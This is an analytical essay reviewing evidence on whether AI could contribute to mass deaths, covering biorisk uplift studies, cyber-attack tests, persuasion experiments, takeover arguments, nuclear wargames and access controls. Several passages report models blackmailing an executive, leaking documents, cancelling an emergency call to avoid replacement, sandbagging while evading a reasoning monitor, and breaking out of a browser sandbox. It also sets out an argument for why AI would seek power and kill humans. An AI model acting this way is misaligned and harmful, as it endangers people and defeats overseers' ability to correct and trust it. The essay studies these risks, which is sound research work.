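Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, examined the evidence that existed before this trial and found it thin. In the earliest study, small groups of students without scientific training used chatbots to plan an attack. The researchers concluded that language models would make pandemic-class agents widely accessible, but they had not checked how far the students would have got with a search engine. RAND then ran a comparison with 45 people and OpenAI ran one with 100, and neither found a statistically significant benefit from AI. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from its model Claude 3 but did not fully publish its methods. The same contractor, Gryphon Scientific, was involved in all three later studies.

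Peppin and colleagues concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk. That conclusion is now dated, and it was always open to the objection that a small study that finds no significant difference may have missed one. Another of their arguments has held up better. Information is an early part of what an attacker needs, and they knew of no study that connected access to a language model with success at the later stages. They asked researchers to analyse the whole process, including skills, materials and laboratories, instead of testing only the information a model can provide.

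Anthropic was among the companies that added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out such help, as its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 records. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in an essay quoted in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that if many malicious but otherwise average people gain an easy way to kill millions, "sooner or later one of them will do it".

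A developer that is too cautious frustrates biologists who want help with ordinary research, while one that is too relaxed might contribute to an epidemic. But a developer could truthfully say "we cannot rule it out" even about a model with a tiny chance of making a difference.

### Known weapons and novel ones

Developers publish their findings in system cards, documents that accompany new models. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model with CB-1 capabilities could significantly help people with a basic technical background make existing weapons. CB-2 covers novel weapons, which a model could help develop by replacing expert researchers or greatly speeding up their work. Novel weapons could kill more people because doctors and governments have at least some preparation for known threats.

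In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. It also treats Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, as not having CB-2 capabilities. Models may be getting closer to that threshold. Anthropic had already said in June that the judgement was much less clear for Mythos 5 than for earlier models, and it thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

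In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the results of Anthropic's latest exercise with teams of experts. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their reports without Mythos 5.2, compared with 8.4 days for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Yet no report so far has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but it overestimated how new its ideas were. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision on CB-2, but he complains that the company hasn't made clear what result would have changed it and doubts that this method would reveal a sudden jump in ability ahead of time.

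OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) defines a "High" rating as meaning that a model could meaningfully help novices create known severe threats, and "Critical" as meaning that it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or could complete the whole process without human intervention. OpenAI treats Astra as High as a precaution and says that laboratory studies may change that rating.

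Astra scored above OpenAI's thresholds on three of the four tests for High, but one of those results depended on how OpenAI scored refusals. Astra correctly answered 63% of the questions about practical laboratory knowledge, below the 80% threshold, and refused many of the others. When OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, as a precaution, the score rose to 90%. Astra passed none of the four tests for Critical. OpenAI set preliminary thresholds for those tests partly by asking outside experts, and it says most of them are difficult to set.

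These ratings are the developers' own judgements. Each company chooses its tests, decides what counts as a pass and can move the threshold, as Anthropic did for novel weapons, according to its August *Risk Report* (2026). Outside testers provide a partial check. SecureBio tested Astra before release, and its score of 57.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test was the highest SecureBio had recorded. But Astra did no better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on another test of knowledge about human pathogens, and did worse on a third test.

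### Breaking into computers

The evidence on computer attacks is stronger, because testers can let a model attack real software in an isolated laboratory and see whether it gets in. Astra is the first model that OpenAI has rated Critical for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it meets either of two conditions:

1. It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems, and develop working attacks on them without human intervention.
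2. It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish when given only a general goal.

To test this, OpenAI's staff gave Astra a widely used web browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised it but offered no ideas. Astra broke out of the browser's protections after 29 hours. Experts then realised that this version of the browser lacked some of the defences in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. Astra gained unauthorised control of the operating system within 12 hours.

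Irregular, an outside security company, reported more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On ten simulated multi-step operations, Astra completed nine at least once and succeeded in 59% of attempts on average. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

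It is not obvious how to reconcile this with a Critical rating. Test conditions may explain part of the difference, because OpenAI let Astra use the web and up to 64 subordinate agents, while Irregular worked without public internet access. The two groups also chose different targets. OpenAI's successes against a browser and an operating system are impressive, but those two targets are a small sample of the "many" critical systems in its definition.

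Some test scores also exaggerate ability. Astra got full marks on a benchmark of known browser flaws, but in one case it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and succeeded by recalling a different published one. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the benchmark from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than its predecessor on this version, and it used two previously unknown flaws.

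The same skill can also make software safer. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities. In the same article, a Mozilla engineer said that each round of work with Claude models had left fewer and subtler bugs in Firefox.

### From an intrusion to deaths

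All of these results end with control of a computer or a network. OpenAI's planning for catastrophe goes beyond this to cover a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the financial system costing billions of dollars. The financial intrusion could meet a financial threshold for catastrophe without killing anybody.

Suppose an AI has broken into a power company's computers. The office network may be separate from the equipment that runs the grid. If the AI reaches that equipment, it has to understand the physical process well enough to do lasting damage and get past mechanical safety devices that no software controls. Staff may also notice and take over by hand. In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within hours by operating switches manually.

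A blackout also has to last a long time to kill large numbers of people. Hospitals have generators and most homes can cope with a cold night, but water, food and medical supplies would run short if the power stayed off for weeks. The death toll would depend on the season, the size of the area and how quickly engineers could replace broken equipment. A model's score on a software test doesn't measure any of these things.

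AI could make some of the steps easier. One system might attack many companies at once, which would stretch the supply of engineers and spare parts. That is a serious possibility, but the tests of Astra provide more evidence about whether AI can break in than about whether the attacks would cause such shortages. The tests do weaken an older reason not to worry, the belief that AI could not get into well-defended software without an expert to guide it.

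### Winning human help

RAND identified four things an AI would need to wipe out humanity, one of which is the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping. The best evidence about persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion.

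In the first, British participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics, so that the researchers could subtract any change not caused by persuasion.

The human persuaders included ordinary members of the public, the winners of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did paid research in advance and could win up to £1,000. Professional canvassers took part in a later experiment.

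| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

Forty-three of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The coaching narrowed the AI's lead but did not eliminate it. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, whereas debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It then made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and the number of claims predicted persuasion well whether or not the claims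 were true.

The AI's advantage therefore comes mostly from volume, so it looks less like a superhuman skill at manipulation. It is still worrying, because an AI doesn't need to write slowly, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that people were largely unable to tell when a persuader's claims were false.

In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity. The AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence, and the canvassers increased it by about 7.

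Most of the effect on opinions wore off. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about four and a half months later.

A plot to kill large numbers of people would need helpers to make sacrifices and do dangerous things, perhaps for months, while keeping it secret. That is far more than giving 21 pence of a bonus to a well-known charity. The participants had also agreed to have the conversation, and they had no colleague or relative nearby telling them to stop. But an AI might not need to reveal its purpose. It could hire people for tasks that look harmless and send millions of messages to find the few who would agree to more. The experiments measured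 the average person's response, which matters less to someone looking for accomplices than the response of the most willing people.

### From a test score to deaths

In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the molecular biologist Steph Guerra agrees with Peppin and colleagues that getting information from a model is only "one small step" towards an attack. She says the risk over the whole pathway is very hard to test. Much the same is true of cyberattacks and persuasion.

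| Link in the chain | Biology | Computer attacks | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model does well on a test | Measured | Measured | Measured |
| A person or an AI completes a real task | Measured for novices with 2025 models | Measured on real software | Measured for small donations |
| Separate tasks become a whole operation | No public evidence | Simulations and some real intrusions | No public evidence |
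| The operation gives someone the means to kill many people | No public evidence | No public evidence | No public evidence |
| Many people die despite the response | No evidence involving AI | No evidence involving AI | No evidence involving AI |

A low score on a test of dangerous capabilities is weaker evidence of safety if the model can underperform on purpose, because it might be hiding what it can do. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 85% to 69%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes. Astra did this because testers asked it to, so the result doesn't show that it hides its abilities unprompted.

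The biology column has a gap at the third link. Participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues never had to set up a laboratory, obtain supplies without attracting attention or complete a project from start to finish. The third link is stronger for computer attacks. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber test, which showed that AI intrusions can happen outside a simulation.

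There is no public record of the complete sequence. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* notes that nobody has documented an AI agent independently starting a biological weapons project, obtaining materials for one or releasing a pathogen. This doesn't show that any step would fail, because researchers can't ethically run some of the necessary experiments, and a government that had run them in secret wouldn't publish the results.

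Small amounts of uplift can still compound over the stages of an attack. If an attack had five stages and AI multiplied the chance of success at each by 1.4, the chance of completing all five would rise by a factor of about 5.4. If AI helped with only one stage, the chance would rise by a factor of 1.4, and if some other stage were practically impossible for the attacker, help with the rest would make almost no difference. The trials so far cover too few stages to show which of these cases is closest to reality. The risk also depends on the attacker's chance of success without AI. A one-in-a-million chance multiplied by 5.4 is still very small for any one person, but the chance that at least one person succeeds is much larger if thousands try.

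No uplift trial or system card measures how many people would die. Researchers have to estimate that with models of epidemics, blackouts and famines, which project how a disaster would unfold, whoever caused it. The death tolls in the billions come from these models, which don't estimate how likely an AI is to cause such a disaster.

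## Who or what would have to intend the deaths

A test score can show that a model would be useful to someone planning a mass killing, but not whether anyone is planning one. In their taxonomy of omnicide, Critch and Tsimerman sort possible catastrophes by intent, regardless of the weapon.

### Five branches

Critch and Tsimerman's decision tree first separates deaths that someone or something intended from those that nobody did. For intended deaths, the next split is by who held the intent: a state, another human institution, a smaller group of individuals, or an AI system. The branches cover every case, because any intent to kill must belong to people, alone or organised, or to a machine. Some cases fit several branches, as when a government starts a war and its AI finishes it. Critch and Tsimerman put each case in the first branch that fits, so the AI branch holds only deaths that no human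 intended. They leave out extinction through falling birth rates, which kills nobody.

The tree covers every case by logic alone, so it doesn't show which branch is likely. Critch and Tsimerman tell one story for each branch to show that it is possible.

| Who intends to kill | What happens in the story | Whom they mean to kill |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | A machine economy crowds out farming | Nobody, apart from some protesters |
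| States | Automated drone fleets retaliate against each other until the war is global | The enemy |
| Institutions | A robotics company at war with governments releases a biological weapon | People outside the company, as a way to force a settlement |
| Individuals | Small groups rehearse a worldwide attack with AI | Everyone |
| AI | AI systems that rule the world stop needing people | Everyone who is left |

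In the unintended case, solar panels replace crops and cause a famine. People can't vote for farming to return, because robots with legal rights outnumber them at elections. The claim that most needs support is that people would lose political power, because a government that still answered to them could end the famine by reserving land for food.

Critch and Tsimerman count an omnicide as intentional if somebody meant to kill a few people and nearly everyone died. They borrow from the legal doctrine of transferred intent, under which someone who aims at one victim and kills another is still a murderer. In the drone war scenario, each government wants only to defend its territory, but its leaders program "red lines" into their fleets to look tough. When one line is crossed, the response crosses another, and politicians can't back down without looking weak.

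The drone war could therefore happen without anyone wanting humanity dead, and the robotics company releases its weapon hoping to negotiate a deal. This matters because people willing to kill an enemy are common. States killed tens of millions of people in twentieth-century wars without trying to kill everyone.

### People who want everyone dead

Very few organised groups have tried to kill as many people as possible without caring who they were. Most terrorists want something from the survivors, such as a withdrawal, a state or a following, and a massacre can lose them the sympathy they need. Brian Jenkins, a terrorism researcher at RAND, wrote in the 1970s that terrorists wanted a lot of people watching, not a lot of people dead. He later revised this as attacks became deadlier. But even the attacks of 11 September 2001, the deadliest terrorist attacks in history, killed about 3,000 people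 and had political aims.

In Critch and Tsimerman's story about individuals, more people come to want to kill everyone. People compete to commit the worst atrocities in simulated worlds, and jokes about destroying humanity give cover to those who mean it. Some want revenge for past genocides or environmental damage. Others want to end suffering, make room for AI, or feel the greatest power a person could have. Small groups then use the simulations to rehearse an attack until they remove its points of failure.

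Critch and Tsimerman cite the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement of 1991 as a group that has called for extinction. It is a poor example of murderous intent, because it asks people to stop having children, not to kill anyone. The idea that the desire to kill everyone would spread is a guess, and decades of pretend massacres in video games have not produced an obvious supply of movements with that aim. Rehearsing mass killing in simulation is more worrying, because a sufficiently accurate simulation would help even a tiny group.

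Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement that Shoko Asahara founded in the 1980s, came closer than almost any other group to having both the desire to kill very large numbers of people and the means to do it. Asahara prophesied a final war that his followers would survive, and the movement tried to arm itself for that war. It had thousands of members, hundreds of millions of dollars by many accounts, and university-trained scientists who spent years working on weapons. As far as anyone knows, its biological weapons killed nobody. Its two large chemical attacks, in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killed just over 20 people and injured thousands.

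Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed imprisoned members of Aum Shinrikyo for a 2011 study by the Center for a New American Security. They found that the group had struggled with practical skills and with the strain of working in secret under an erratic leader. The subway attack was also rushed because the leaders expected a police raid. Despite these failures, Danzig and colleagues still worried about such groups, and compared the risk to Russian roulette, in which most of the chambers are empty.

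Aum is good evidence that a strong wish to kill, a great deal of money and trained staff were not enough in the 1990s, but it is weaker evidence about a similar group today. Aum lacked some of the knowledge it needed, and AI might supply that, though the trial with 153 beginners suggests that people don't easily turn knowledge from a chatbot into laboratory skill. AI would have helped less with Asahara's judgement or the approaching police.

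### From almost any aim to killing

An AI might want people dead without hating them. The philosopher David Chalmers once asked for the argument that advanced AI would destroy humanity, set out as premises and a conclusion, and *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* is an attempt to provide it. The argument concerns AI that can reason about all the hard sciences about as well as people can. The essay concedes that people who expect disaster reached that view by weighing many kinds of evidence, not by a neat deduction. The part about motives goes roughly like this:

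1. By default, such an AI will have goals, in the sense that it competently steers the world towards particular outcomes.
2. For most goals, an AI that understands its situation will do better if it keeps running, keeps its goal, and gains power and resources.
3. Humans are possible threats to it, and they use resources, and are made of resources, that it could put to other ends.
4. So unless its goal gives weight to human welfare, it has a reason to kill all humans if it finds a cheap and reliable enough way.
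5. Developers don't know how to make an AI value human survival, and they probably won't learn in time.
6. Therefore early AI of this kind will probably want to kill all humans if it can.

Whether it could is a further premise, and the argument about overpowering humanity is an attempt to establish it.

The first premise requires less than the word "goals" suggests. The AI doesn't need to be conscious, have a picture of itself, or pursue one stable aim, and several systems working together could do the steering. The essay's reason for expecting goals is that original scientific work is so hard that a system has to direct its thinking relentlessly at the few questions that matter, and a system that can steer its own thoughts that well will be difficult to keep from steering the world.

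However, whether an AI has a reason to kill depends on how far its goal extends. An AI that wants to prove as many theorems as possible, forever, could use all of the world's farmland, but one that wants to finish a proof by Friday has little use for it. Developers might therefore try to build systems that pursue modest aims without much effort. The essay argues that such limits tend to make a system less useful, and that a system that doesn't try very hard might still find it convenient to build another that does. These are reasons to doubt that modest aims would be a secure safeguard, but they don't show that most systems will have unlimited aims.

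The fourth premise includes the condition "cheap and reliable enough". An AI that people could catch, or that needed them to run its power stations, would have good reasons to cooperate with them. The essay cites earlier work for the general point that agents of similar strength have reasons to compromise and trade, while an agent with a large advantage can take what it wants. On this argument, an AI might work well with people for years and then kill them because its position had changed, even though its aims had not.

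Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, thinks the fear confuses intelligence with a wish to dominate. In a 2019 article for Scientific American, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that humans want to survive and dominate because evolution gave them those drives, and that machines, which didn't evolve that way, would have them only if somebody built them in.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a clever machine will develop a lust for power, but the argument above doesn't assume that it will. The argument requires that the AI have an aim and understand that being switched off would frustrate it. Even an AI with no fear of death can't bring the coffee if somebody has switched it off. LeCun's other answer is stronger, and it denies the fifth premise. He expects engineers to build in objectives that keep machines obedient, and to improve them through experience, much as they made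 jet engines reliable. Engineers learned from jet engines that failed, and the disagreement is largely about whether a very capable AI would let people learn from its failures in the same way.

### Why an AI in control might spare people

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, and Ryan Greenblatt, of the research group Redwood Research, take the possibility of an AI takeover seriously but doubt that it would necessarily kill everyone. One of their reasons is that an AI that could expand into space would lose almost nothing by leaving the Earth to its inhabitants, since the planet receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. The AI might spare people if it cared about them even slightly, and training on human writing could leave it with some such concern. It might also spare them because it expected other powerful agents it could one day meet to treat it better for having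 done so.

Neither of them treats this as a guarantee that an AI would spare humans. An AI might kill people to take control, or its industry might make the planet too hot to live on. It might also take an unkind interest in humans. The argument that sparing humans would take few resources is least relevant at the beginning, when an AI would have only the Earth's resources and people could still fight back.

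In a 2024 essay, Yudkowsky answered the argument that an AI would spare the Earth because doing so would take only a tiny share of its resources. He argued that Bernard Arnault, then worth about $170 billion, would not give a stranger $77 just because he could afford it, although $77 was about the same share of his fortune as the Earth's sunlight is of the Sun's output. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page on the website for their book, he and Soares call it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone by consuming the Earth for resources to pursue some goal. They don't claim to be certain, and they compare the book's title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison and who might, with a miracle cure, survive paralysed.

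The comparison with Arnault shows that an AI would need some reason to spare humans, even if doing so took few of its resources. But a billionaire who cared even a little about the stranger could give away the $77 without noticing, so the dispute is about whether training would leave an AI with a little care for humans, and what kind of care. Nobody can yet measure that in a system capable of taking over. Yudkowsky and Soares think people shouldn't build the AI in either case. But the number of deaths depends heavily on the answer, and could range from comparatively few, if the AI cared about humans and the takeover itself were not very violent, to everyone.

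### The executive in the server room

Researchers can't give a model a real opportunity to kill people, so they test models in fictional scenarios. In June 2025, Anthropic published tests of 16 leading models from several companies. According to the law professor Peter Salib's *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (2025), the testers gave each model a job as a company's email agent, a harmless goal such as promoting American industry, and access to the company's messages.

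In one test, each model read that an executive called Kyle was about to replace it and that he was having an affair. Five leading models from five companies blackmailed him in 79% to 96% of runs. In another test, the models faced no threat of replacement, but the company's plans conflicted with their goal and an apparent competitor asked for confidential documents. All 16 models leaked the documents, at rates from 4% to 100%.

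The most extreme test put Kyle in a server room that was running out of oxygen. An automatic call to emergency services had to pass through the model, which could cancel it. On average, the models cancelled the call in about 60% of runs. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 94% of runs and Claude Opus 4 in 65%, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 never did.

Models rarely misbehaved in control runs, where they faced no threat of replacement. None of them blackmailed anyone, and the only leak occurred in one of a hundred samples from one model. Salib concludes that the harmful acts were purposeful, at least in the sense that they responded to incentives. Some models also wrote out their reasons, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote that cancelling the call would guarantee that Kyle could not go ahead with the replacement. This resembles the third and fourth premises of the argument from aims, with one person as the threat and an easy,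 reliable way to remove him. Salib notes, however, that researchers are unsure how well a model's written reasoning reflects the process behind its actions.

The programmer and blogger Simon Willison called the server-room test "particularly contrived". The blackmail test was artificial too, because some of its emails showed that colleagues had already tried and failed to change Kyle's mind. Salib accepts that the tests left the models few options and that the 96% blackmail rate does not predict how often AI systems used in offices will blackmail managers.

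The models may also have realised that the situation was invented. Salib thinks this would make the results more worrying, because models that said they suspected a test behaved better than those that didn't. But a model could also treat the situation as a story without saying so, and in a story, a trapped enemy and a cancel button strongly suggest that a murder will follow. Real behaviour could therefore be worse or better than the test results, and we can't tell which from the published rates.

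*Narration-of-Thought* (2026), a later paper about a method of guiding models' ethical reasoning, repeated the blackmail and espionage tests, but not the server-room test, and got very different results. It reports that every model clearly refused to leak the documents. In the blackmail test, models refused or their answers were cut off by the length limit while they seemed to be moving toward a refusal. Developers may have made their models safer. The original tests were also public by then, so models could have learned to handle those particular stories without becoming safer in general. The paper calls for harder and less public tests.

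### Language models in a nuclear crisis

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes simulated crises run at King's College London between two fictional nuclear powers, each led by Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. They then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match what they had announced. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

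In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for a battlefield. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic strike, the kind that destroys a country. Eight of the options were concessions, and no model ever chose one, even when it was losing. Opponents backed down after only a quarter of nuclear moves.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had a deadline. Without one, it was restrained, lost every game against the other models, and used tactical nuclear weapons only 17% of the time. When it knew which turn the game would end on, it used them in every game. A tester who had seen only the open-ended games would have thought it cautious.

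Three games ended in all-out nuclear war, but only Gemini chose it, on the fourth turn of one game. The other two wars resulted from a rule Payne had added to imitate accidents, which sometimes replaced a nuclear-level move with a more aggressive one. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one game and a wider campaign of nuclear strikes in the other, and the rule changed both moves to all-out war.

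The LessWrong post *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* criticises this rule at length. Accidents could only escalate a crisis. They had a 5% to 15% chance of affecting each nuclear-level move, and 46 occurred in the 21 games. Payne's charts of the models' behaviour include the moves that the rule altered. The post also points out that even the most aggressive model used nuclear weapons in at most 11% of its moves, which sounds far less aggressive than nuclear use in 95% of games.

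Both figures can be right. The games averaged about 16 turns, so the two sides together made about 31 moves per game. If each move had an independent 11% chance of being a nuclear strike, 97% of games would include at least one. A small chance of a strike on each move can therefore make a strike nearly certain over a long crisis. The criticism of the accident rule is sound for all-out war, which was deliberate in only one of the 21 games. It is less damaging to the findings about concessions, because the rule can't explain why nobody ever made one.

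In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026), two specialists in nuclear wargaming object to treating such games as evidence of how humans would behave in a crisis. They think the models escalate because of the text they were trained on. The classic books on nuclear strategy focus on threats and resolve, governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use their weapons, and much less has been written about accepting defeat. This explanation is plausible but hard to test, and the results are just as relevant to how models behave if it is correct.

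A more serious problem is that the models were playing assigned roles. Payne's briefing described one side's leader as unpredictable and tolerant of risk, so Gemini was partly following instructions when it called its unpredictability "a tool, not just a trait". Aggression also helped models to win. Playing an aggressive leader well does not show that a model is inclined to kill, though this would be less reassuring if the model had real weapons and the same instructions.

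In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models from American and Chinese companies for a single decision in each of 151 scenarios written by experts. About half the scenarios were about escalation, and a model could recommend no escalation, or the threat or use of conventional or nuclear force. Models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their answers, depending on the model, and nearly all of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended actual use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, although it was also the model most likely to recommend no escalation.

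Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and a model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the escalation prompts. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Three models chose them more often when the prompt said that the country's survival was at stake and mentioned a nuclear strike as a possible response. Language may also matter. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English, which is the subject of *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026).

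It is therefore hard to describe a model's propensity to use nuclear weapons with a single number, because the rate depends on the country, the wording and the deadline, and partly on chance. The average over many prompts could be low even if the rate in one kind of crisis were very high.

None of these models could launch anything. In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Payne says that "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but adds that militaries already use such models to support decisions. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary from the British defence institute, likewise argues that the main effect of AI is on how people think about escalation and risk. Critch and Tsimerman's tree would classify a war that began this way under states, because the leaders who took the advice would have meant to kill an enemy.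 A model that tends to escalate could therefore contribute to a very large number of deaths without having any aims of its own.

### A clean record without an opportunity

If a future model goes through 1,000 tests like these and never harms anyone, a common statistical rule of thumb puts its true rate of harm in such situations probably below 0.3%. That would be reassuring for an assistant that rarely meets such a situation. But if copies of the model met a million of them a year, they could still commit almost 3,000 harmful acts that year. Even one failure would be too many if the decision could kill millions of people.

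The rule of thumb also assumes that the tests resemble real conditions. According to the argument from aims, an AI has a reason to kill only when it has an easy and reliable way to do it. A dangerous AI that was still weak, or that recognised the test, would therefore behave as well as a harmless one, and testers couldn't tell the two apart however many times they repeated the test.

A low rate is better evidence against simpler dangers. It can show that a model doesn't resort to violence whenever it is threatened with replacement, or recommend a nuclear strike in every crisis. It is also more informative about a model that can't tell tests from real use or plan far ahead, because that model would be less able to wait for a better moment to act. A high rate also needs careful interpretation, but it at least disproves the claim that a model would never do such a thing under any instructions.

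Airline pilots have earned passengers' trust over many real flights. No AI has a comparable record of holding the power to kill millions of people, and it would be reckless to collect one. Researchers can study how a model handles smaller but real opportunities for misuse, such as access to money or permissions, when it has no reason to suspect a test. They can also look inside the model for signs of unstated aims. A good record with small powers would be some evidence of how the model would use great power, but the argument from aims gives a specific reason its behaviour might change, which is that it would no longer need anyone's cooperation.

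## What a system can reach and who can use it

A model can kill people only through someone who uses it or something it controls. Some researchers therefore think it makes little sense to call a model safe or dangerous without saying where it runs and who uses it.

### Whether safety belongs to the model

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, give the example of phishing, in which a deceptive email tricks someone into opening a harmful file or web page. In their small tests, language models wrote persuasive emails tailored to particular people. But the text of such an email, perhaps about an urgent deadline, is ordinary. The harmful part is in the file or web page, which the model has no access to. The only way to guarantee that a model never writes a phishing email is to have it refuse to write emails at all.

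They think the same is true of biological weapons. Most of the questions an attacker would ask are about general biology, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to guarantee that it never helped one. Similarly, a propagandist could ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add misleading context afterwards.

Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The same output can be harmless or harmful, depending on who uses it and why.
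2. A model knows little about this beyond what the user tells it, and a malicious user can lie or leave things out.
3. So the model often can't tell a harmful request from a harmless one.
4. If it refuses both, it fails honest users, and if it answers both, it helps malicious ones.
5. Therefore changes to the model alone can't prevent misuse, and most defences have to be somewhere else.

Safety engineers have long considered context when judging whether other machines are safe. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (2025) describes safety as a property of a whole system that is "inherently sensitive to its context".

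Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions. They think models should refuse to make sexual images of children or reproduce memorised copyrighted text, because both are harmful however they are used. They had also listed sexual images of adults made without consent, until a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether somebody consented. They now say that many developers refuse to generate any nude images and that this is a worthwhile trade-off. Their argument is mainly about misuse, and they think it applies less strongly to accidents.

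That correction weakens the fourth step. Refusing all requests to write emails would be absurd, because almost everyone needs to write them, but refusing all requests of another kind may be sensible if few honest users would lose anything or if the harm could be enormous. In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful.

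Which view is right depends on how many honest people want the same help. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument fits ordinary-looking requests, such as for an email or a lesson in growing cells, because many honest people make them. Cullen's reply fits requests such as one for the design of a deadlier virus, because refusing them would hinder hardly any honest people and could prevent a great deal of harm.

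An AI's own tendency to deceive or attack people is also largely a property of the model. It stays with the model wherever people install it, and it doesn't depend on the model missing a person's hidden purpose. Instructions can strengthen or weaken it, though, and how many people the model could hurt depends on what it controls.

### Users, tools and physical systems

A developer that runs a model on its own computers decides who may use it, and can check identities, block requests, keep records and ban people. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is much easier to look back over the hundreds of queries from one account than to judge each query as it arrives.

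A vaccine researcher might ask which parts of a virus human antibodies recognise, but so might somebody planning an attack. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes that AI systems refuse such questions by default and answer only users who have proved their identity or shown a biosafety certificate. An identity check costs less than $2 per user, and Wybitul estimates that requiring one for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. However, the scheme is untested. It would also link people's names to their questions, and it could shut out scientists in countries whose certificates nobody recognises.

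Such checks would not stop a qualified person with a hidden aim. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, who would have passed almost any identity check, sent the letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. He died before he could stand trial.

A model's reach also depends on the tools connected to it. A model that only produces text needs a person to act on its output, while an agent may be able to send messages, spend money or run laboratory equipment itself. Developers can limit an agent's permissions or require a human to approve important steps. Unlike identity checks, these limits can restrain an AI that misbehaves without any malicious user.

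A mass killing would require materials and machines as well as tools. Laboratories have locks, suppliers can check their customers, and power stations have mechanical safety devices that operate independently of software. These barriers work the same way whether a person or an AI made the plan.

| Barrier | What it can stop | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks and bans | Strangers and known offenders | Trusted users with hidden aims |
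| Filters on questions and answers | Requests that are recognisably dangerous | Requests that look ordinary |
| Limits on tools and permissions | An AI that acts on its own, or for a malicious user | People who follow its advice by hand |
| Security around the model's weights | Thieves who would run a copy without filters | Insiders and the most capable states |
| Checks on materials and laboratories | Plans that need controlled supplies | People with legitimate access, and attacks made entirely through computers |
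| Separation of critical machinery from networks | Commands sent from far away | Staff on the site, and faults in the machinery itself |

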